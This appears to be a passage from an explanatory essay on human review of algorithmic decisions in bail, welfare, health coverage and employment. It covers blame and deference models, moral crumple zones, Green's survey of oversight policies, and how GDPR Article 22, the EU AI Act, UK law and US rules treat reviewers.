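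Suppose *F* is 1 and *H* is 4. With no added blame (*B* = 0), workers grant requests when they believe the risk is below 20%. If *B* is 5, the threshold falls to 10%.

Suppose a judge believes a defendant's risk is 15%. Without added blame, the judge's expected loss is 0.6 from releasing him and 0.85 from jailing him, so the judge releases him. Added blame raises the expected loss from release to 1.35, so the judge jails him, even though the judge's opinion of him hasn't changed. The same happens to every defendant with a believed risk between 10% and 20%, only because the recommendation has made a mistaken release worse for the judge.

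A favourable recommendation can have the reverse effect. If it shields the judge from some of the blame, as in Albright's account of Kentucky, and *H* falls from 4 to 2, the threshold rises to 1/3, or about 33%. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a favourable recommendation makes a needless refusal worse for the decision-maker. Raising *F* from 1 to 2 while *H* stays at 4 gives the same 33%, so a researcher who saw only the judges' decisions could not tell which had happened. Protection from blame seems the more likely explanation for bail, because a needless detention is so hard to detect.

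Paperwork differs from blame because the worker has to do it even when the override turns out well. McLaughlin and Spiess discuss this as a variation on their model. If each override adds a burden *d*, in time or trouble, the threshold becomes (*F* − *d*)/(*F* + *H*). With the original numbers and a *d* of 0.5, it is again 10%. But once *d* reaches 1, the worker refuses everyone with an adverse recommendation. That includes people the worker is certain would do no harm, whose requests a worker who feared only blame would still grant.

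An agency can use this difference by checking whether workers follow adverse recommendations even for people they consider perfectly safe. If they do, the agency should look at its forms and approval rules before it tries to reassure staff about blame.

### What the model leaves out

The formula has no term for sympathy. Keisha, the child protection worker who got a dumpster and helped a mother clear her house, changed the risk rather than choosing between two fixed options. Sympathy could also raise *F*, if a worker feels the consequences of a refusal more strongly after meeting the person, but the model doesn't explain why one worker feels this and another doesn't.

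The model also leaves out prejudice. Judges in Kentucky departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score, according to Albright. A judge might believe that a Black defendant is more dangerous than the score indicates, which raises *p*, or might care less about jailing him needlessly, which lowers *F*. The decision would look the same in both cases, and lowering *B* would not correct either bias.

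Workload affects workers' judgment as well as the burden of paperwork. A police officer with 20 new cases a day may never form a separate belief about each woman's danger, and so has nothing to compare with the threshold. The model also depends on the worker knowing there is a request. Lobna Hemid's brother-in-law was told that a low score made it pointless to ask the police for help, and parents in Allegheny don't know that a decision is under way. A worker can set a very low *F* for a refusal simply because nobody has told them how it would harm the person.

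McLaughlin and Spiess also assume that the tool's designer and the worker agree about the costs of mistakes, apart from the added blame. They acknowledge that where they disagree, pressure to follow the tool might improve decisions. In New York, for example, judges may put too little weight on needless detention. If so, making them more reluctant to override a release recommendation could bring their decisions closer to the purpose of the bail law.

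### The moral crumple zone

A worker can also take the blame for a system that they barely control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a worker to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the person operating it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the automatic controls disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly a plane they had mostly been monitoring. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The stall warning made matters worse because it stopped at very steep angles and started again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

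American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Some mentioned only later that Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun replacing the sensors. Elish objects to explanations that stop at the last person who touched the controls. She does not claim that the pilots made no mistakes, and she notes that automation has made flying much safer overall.

Similarly, news coverage of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant focused on the operators who had shut off the cooling pumps. But the operators needed to know the water level, and the control room had no gauge that measured it directly. Managers had also put off repairs.

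Operators are not always blamed when a system fails. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. Technicians had entered the commands, but the machine's display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that people are more likely to blame operators soon after a well-publicised accident, and when the operators seem to have been able to prevent it.

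Arkansas's nurses were closer to the Therac-25 technicians, because they had no power over the hours and clients sued the state. naviHealth's coordinators and many hospital nurses are closer to the pilots, because they have some formal authority but work in conditions that make it hard to use. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the danger for a nurse whose job has become checking a medical chatbot. If the chatbot recommends a drug that would harm the patient, the nurse gets the blame for not catching it.

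Experiments give this worry some support. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described a harmful mistake in a bank's loan processing to about 1,800 participants, without saying which of two teammates had caused it. Participants rated a human 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person. This held even when they were asked to imagine being the human. They seemed to see the AI as less free to act otherwise.

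These cases were imagined, and comparing two kinds of teammate is a poor guide to how people divide blame between a worker and an employer. In the best-documented disputes, institutions have received much of the blame. Escarraman's family won its case against the Spanish state, and the suit over nH Predict is against UnitedHealth.

A crumple zone does not necessarily make workers defer to a tool. Suppose a judge expects 5 points of extra blame for any harm after a release, whatever the tool recommended. In the simplified model, this adds to *H*, not *B*, so the threshold is 10% for everyone. The judge becomes harsher even towards people with a favourable recommendation. Blame gives workers a reason to follow the tool only if they expect more blame for defying it than for following it.

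### When deference is the better decision

A worker should often defer to a tool when it forecasts better than they do and they have no relevant information that the tool lacks. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 10% chance of missing court, while a well-tested tool puts it at 30%. If the judge has seen only the criminal record that the tool used, it is reasonable to move their estimate towards 30%, and that may mean refusing release. Court records would show the same agreement from a judge who still believed 10% but was afraid to act on it, even though the tool hadn't changed that judge's estimate.

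The general evidence gives workers reason to be modest about improving on a good tool. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms and people assisted by algorithms, in which the assisted people did best in only 16. McLaughlin and Spiess also cite a meta-analysis that found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, particularly when making decisions.

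But an average includes people who overrode without a good reason. The useful overrides in the earlier cases usually began with a fact the tool didn't have. Adam Hart saw a dialysis catheter, and Allegheny's screeners could read records a software fault had kept from the model. A warehouse manager may know that a conveyor stopped. But a judge who holds an old warrant against a defendant counts it twice if the score already includes it. A worker who can't name anything the tool lacked should hesitate before overriding it, in either direction.

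Tools can be built to let workers use such knowledge. McLaughlin and Spiess ran an online experiment in which each participant made 25 hiring decisions with one of several algorithms. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow its advice only when they were uncertain. Participants who used it did better than both people without help and the best algorithm alone. The hiring task was hypothetical, so the result may not apply in a courtroom or a hospital ward.

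Even a perfect forecast would supply only *p*. Someone would still have to judge how bad a needless refusal is, and the person's stated wish usually belongs in that judgment. A tool might correctly predict that an old man will probably fall if he walks to the toilet alone, while he would still rather take the chance. A nurse can accept that forecast without accepting the rule that he stay in bed. In child welfare, the harm from mistakenly leaving a family alone falls mainly on the child, so a parent's wish cannot carry the same weight. When a Spanish officer follows the scores in deciding whom to guard, a woman who gets less protection than she asked for may be losing it to someone in greater danger.

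## What the law asks of a human in the loop

An agency that says a human reviews its algorithm's output may be making a legal claim as well as describing how its office works. Some laws put special limits on decisions that a computer makes alone, and those limits may not apply if a human reviews the decision. Other laws require human oversight, and the agency uses a reviewer to comply.

Suppose an online lender in Germany turns down a woman's loan application. If software made the decision alone, European data protection law lets her ask for a human review, give her side and contest the result. If an employee saw her score and clicked "reject", the lender can argue that she has none of those rights because a person took part, even if that person spent only three seconds on the decision.

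### Green's survey of human oversight policies

Green sorted 41 policy documents from around the world by the role they set out for the human. Most were proposed or enacted laws. The rest were official guidance, or manuals, policies and court rulings about American risk assessment tools.

| What the policy asks for | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant decisions made "solely" by a computer | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Most high-stakes government tools already have a human decision-maker, and token involvement can avoid the rule |
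| Human discretion over the decision | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions | People often override good advice and follow bad advice |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful" precisely |

The documents that call for meaningful input suggest that the reviewer should be able to disagree with the tool, understand how it works, and weigh everything relevant to the case. Green replies that judges can already disagree with their tools and often do so badly. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

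Green's first criticism is therefore that people can't reliably do what these policies require. The second is that the policies make flawed tools look acceptable and shift blame from the leaders who chose the tools to the staff who use them. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

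Reassurance about human discretion can become circular, as it did in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in *Loomis*. The court allowed judges to consult a risk score at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that changes none is useless.

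### Institutional oversight

Green would make agencies justify a tool before they use it. An agency would first have to show that the tool doesn't cross a "red line", a use that no amount of accuracy could make acceptable. It would then consider how much individual judgment the decision needs and how strong the evidence is that the tool is reliable. If a decision needs a lot of judgment and the tool is unreliable, people should decide without it. The software could do most of the work when the decision needs little judgment and the tool is reliable.

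Under Green's proposal, an agency would test people and software together if they would share a decision, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use the tool. None of the policies in the survey required such a test before deployment. The agency would also publish its case, which the public or an elected body would have to approve. Green models this approval step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

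The best reply to Green is that some workers do catch errors, as Allegheny's screeners did with faulty scores. Green mentions the Allegheny study but sets it against other evidence that algorithmic errors make experts' judgments worse. However, the screeners had independent records and the authority to act on them, and a law could require that workers have both.

Advance approval also can't replace someone who can stop a mistake in an individual case. A council might rightly approve a sepsis protocol that helps most patients, but a nurse would still have to notice the one with a dialysis catheter. Approval by elected officials doesn't guarantee careful scrutiny either. In Arkansas, a legislative committee approved the home-care formula the same week a judge banned it.

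Green would require agencies to prove that human oversight works, and would presume it ineffective until they do, but doesn't propose removing the human. Requiring proof is fair for a new tool, though the Allegheny evidence suggests that the presumption is too pessimistic where reviewers have independent information and the authority to use it.

### Five questions to ask of a rule

The cases in earlier sections suggest what a reviewer needs in order to protect anyone:

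1. Must the reviewer have the power to change the result?
2. Must the reviewer have enough time and information?
3. Does the rule protect the reviewer from reprisal for disagreeing with the tool?
4. Must someone hear the person affected?
5. If the person's objection fails, must someone record why?

Arkansas's nurses had no power to change the result, Poland's counsellors had little time, naviHealth's coordinators had reason to fear for their jobs, and Allegheny's parents had no chance to speak. The final question matters because if a file records only "reviewed, no change", a reader can't tell whether the reviewer considered an objection or never read it.

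### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that national or EU law authorises. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, as it might for a public agency, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

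European regulators' guidance says that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidance doesn't set a minimum time for a review or protect a reviewer who disagrees.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test to Uber, which had closed some drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic. Drivers had used their right to request their personal data to uncover such problems. Turki (2026) also mentions this tactic in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*.

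In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some scores that a human uses afterwards. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's reading, neither company might have to explain the score, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

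The ruling makes it harder to escape Article 22 by putting a human at the end of the process. But the court didn't say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing on it strongly. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. It is less clear whether the ruling would apply if staff overrode one score in five, or overrode scores only when they spotted a clerical error.

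The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, described this as a move away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, made a similar criticism. But EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, seemed to have dropped the change.

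The Council of the EU announced an agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White (*EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be designed for human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the maker must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Under the Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority", support them, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

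These duties deal well with the question of power. They also cover information and training, but "support" need not include time, so a hospital could comply on paper while giving a nurse two minutes for each alert. Neither article protects an overseer who disagrees with the system or requires anyone to hear the person affected. The logs record what the system did, which is useful in an investigation, but they need not include the person's objection or the reason the objection failed.

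According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, someone who has suffered an adverse decision has a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This might help a rejected applicant appeal, but it comes after the decision. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right may have limited practical effect, partly because it covers only high-risk systems.

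Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand, citing delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that will enforce the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* page, they now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The first group includes tools for employment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review.

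The right to an explanation has not been postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply until the new dates. It is doubtful that anyone could rely on the right before then.

The same regulation weakened a general duty on training. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, only to take measures to support that understanding. The stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains, but it too has been postponed until December 2027 at the earliest.

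### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning automated assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

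The Act's use of the word "meaningful" makes it harder to defend having a person simply approve whatever the algorithm recommends. But the Act doesn't say how much time or authority that person needs for their involvement to be meaningful, and it lets a minister specify cases that do or don't qualify. It also relaxes the old restrictions on solely automated decisions, which now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

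Organisations that automate significant decisions must tell people about them, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. These safeguards don't apply when a human was meaningfully involved from the start. These provisions therefore wouldn't require a benefits officer who carefully reads a claimant's file to speak to the claimant.

### Platform workers and warehouse workers

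The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 comes closest to answering all five questions. It covers people who find work through digital labour platforms, such as app-based couriers and drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

A platform must have enough staff to oversee its automated systems, with the training and authority to override them. The directive protects those staff from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can discuss an automated decision with a contact person with suitable training and authority, and can ask for a review. The platform then has two weeks to give a substantiated written reply.

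The directive's protection from reprisal covers staff who oversee the system but doesn't expressly extend to the contact person who hears the worker. If a platform gives the two jobs to different people, the person most likely to sympathise with a courier may also be the easiest to punish.

Most warehouse staff fall outside the directive because of how it defines a platform. A platform must provide a service at a customer's request, at least partly by electronic means, and organising individuals' paid work must be an essential part of that service. Online shoppers order goods, not a picker's work. Tracking pickers as closely as a delivery app tracks couriers doesn't by itself make a warehouse a platform. Its workers must rely on the GDPR, national employment law and, from December 2027, the AI Act. The AI Act will require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a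 high-risk system at work, but not to hear their views.

### American rules on coverage and employment

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. But federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans involved in the nH Predict lawsuit, require a physician or other suitable health professional to review a denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. The plan must consider the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare told plans that a predicted length of stay could not by itself justify ending a patient's care.

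These rules are fairly strong on power and information. A denial must give specific reasons, and a patient who appeals can present evidence. But the patient has no right to speak to the first reviewer, and the rules don't protect a reviewer whose employer thinks she approves too much care. The rules also set deadlines for a decision but no minimum time for reading the file. The agency proposed further safeguards on AI in late 2024 but left them out of the rule it finalised in April 2025.

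Since January 2025, California law has prohibited health insurers from letting AI deny care on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified clinician must make that decision and must consider the recommendation of the doctor who requested the treatment, so the reviewer hears the patient's side through that doctor. But federal law generally overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage, so the California law would do little for most of the nursing-home patients whose stays naviHealth managed.

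Employment rules vary by state and city. New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring and promotion tools since July 2023. Employers must commission a yearly bias audit and notify candidates, but they don't need to have anyone review individual results. The city applies the law only when an employer relies on a tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human's conclusion. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by treating the score as one modest factor among several. The law doesn't cover discipline or dismissal.

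California's privacy regulations, adopted in 2025, cover dismissal and the assignment of work, and gave businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply. They apply where software replaces human decision-making, which it does unless a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is much clearer than the British one, but an employer who meets it owes the worker no hearing under these regulations.

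### What the rules leave out

| Rule | Power to change the result | Time and information | Protection from reprisal | Hearing the person | Recording why an objection failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | In guidance | Information, in guidance | No | Mainly if the decision was solely automated | Not expressly |
| UK data law | Implied | Not specified | No | Only without meaningful human involvement | Not expressly |
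| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes | Information, training and support | No | No | No |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes | Training and enough staff | Yes, for overseers | Yes | Yes, in a written reply |
| Medicare Advantage | Yes | Patient's records | No | On appeal | Partly, through reasons for denial |
| California privacy regulations | Yes | Information | No | In some appeals | Not expressly |
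| New York City hiring law | No | No | No | No | No |

Legislators have paid most attention to the reviewer's power. They have most often left out protection from reprisal, although evidence from naviHealth and Amazon's Polish managers suggests that power is much less useful without it. No rule in the table sets a minimum review time, which may be sensible because cases differ. A regulator could still ask how many files each reviewer handles in a day.

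Other laws fill some of these gaps. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the United States Supreme Court held that the state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their benefits, and that the official who decides must give reasons and identify the evidence. Employment law may protect some workers who refuse to follow a harmful instruction, but a nurse or caseworker may not know about this protection because it is in a different body of law.

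An official description of a reviewer's role can also hide gaps. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a Dutch city's public register of its algorithms. The entry for a welfare eligibility tool described caseworkers as having discretion over the final decision and explained how to complain. In workshops and interviews, eight people from the city, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices helped identify hazards that the register didn't reveal, including that people might be unable to contest a wrongful decision.

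### An agency with a 95% agreement rate

A hypothetical city agency pays disabled people a transport allowance. Each year its software recommends ending 2,000 allowances. Staff follow 1,900 of the recommendations and override 100, and the agency publishes the 95% agreement rate as proof that trained professionals oversee the system.

An agreement rate doesn't show how often workers sided with the software when someone objected. Of the 2,000 people, 125 object before the decision, and their cases could include anywhere from none to all of the 100 overrides.

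An auditor who asks the five questions finds that a reviewer can restore an allowance only with a manager's signature. Each reviewer handles 60 files in a seven-hour day, or seven minutes per file. The screen shows the score but not the claimant's medical letters. Annual appraisals compare each reviewer's override rate with the team's average. Objections go to a complaints team, which opens them after payments have stopped. The file then shows a code for "reviewed" but no reason.

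The 95% agreement rate may count against the agency. Green notes that some official guidance would treat decisions as solely automated if humans agree with the software too often. In Europe, a claimant's lawyer could cite the rate as evidence that the human review was a formality.

The agency shouldn't respond by telling staff to override the software more often. If the software is right 95% of the time, careful reviewers may well follow it 95% of the time, and an override quota would push them into changing correct decisions. Green makes the related point that an agency that needs frequent overrides because it doesn't trust its tool should fix the tool or stop using it.

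A better test would be to copy 40 old files, add a serious error to each, such as another person's medical record, and mix them into the reviewers' work without letting the results affect any real claimant. If reviewers catch 34 of the errors, the agency has some evidence of oversight, but if they catch three, they need more time or information, or are afraid to disagree.

The test wouldn't show how reviewers treat objections. To find that out, the agency would have to send each objection to a reviewer before the payments stop, and have the reviewer write down what the claimant said and why it did or didn't change the result. With 125 objections a year, reviewers would write two or three short notes a week.
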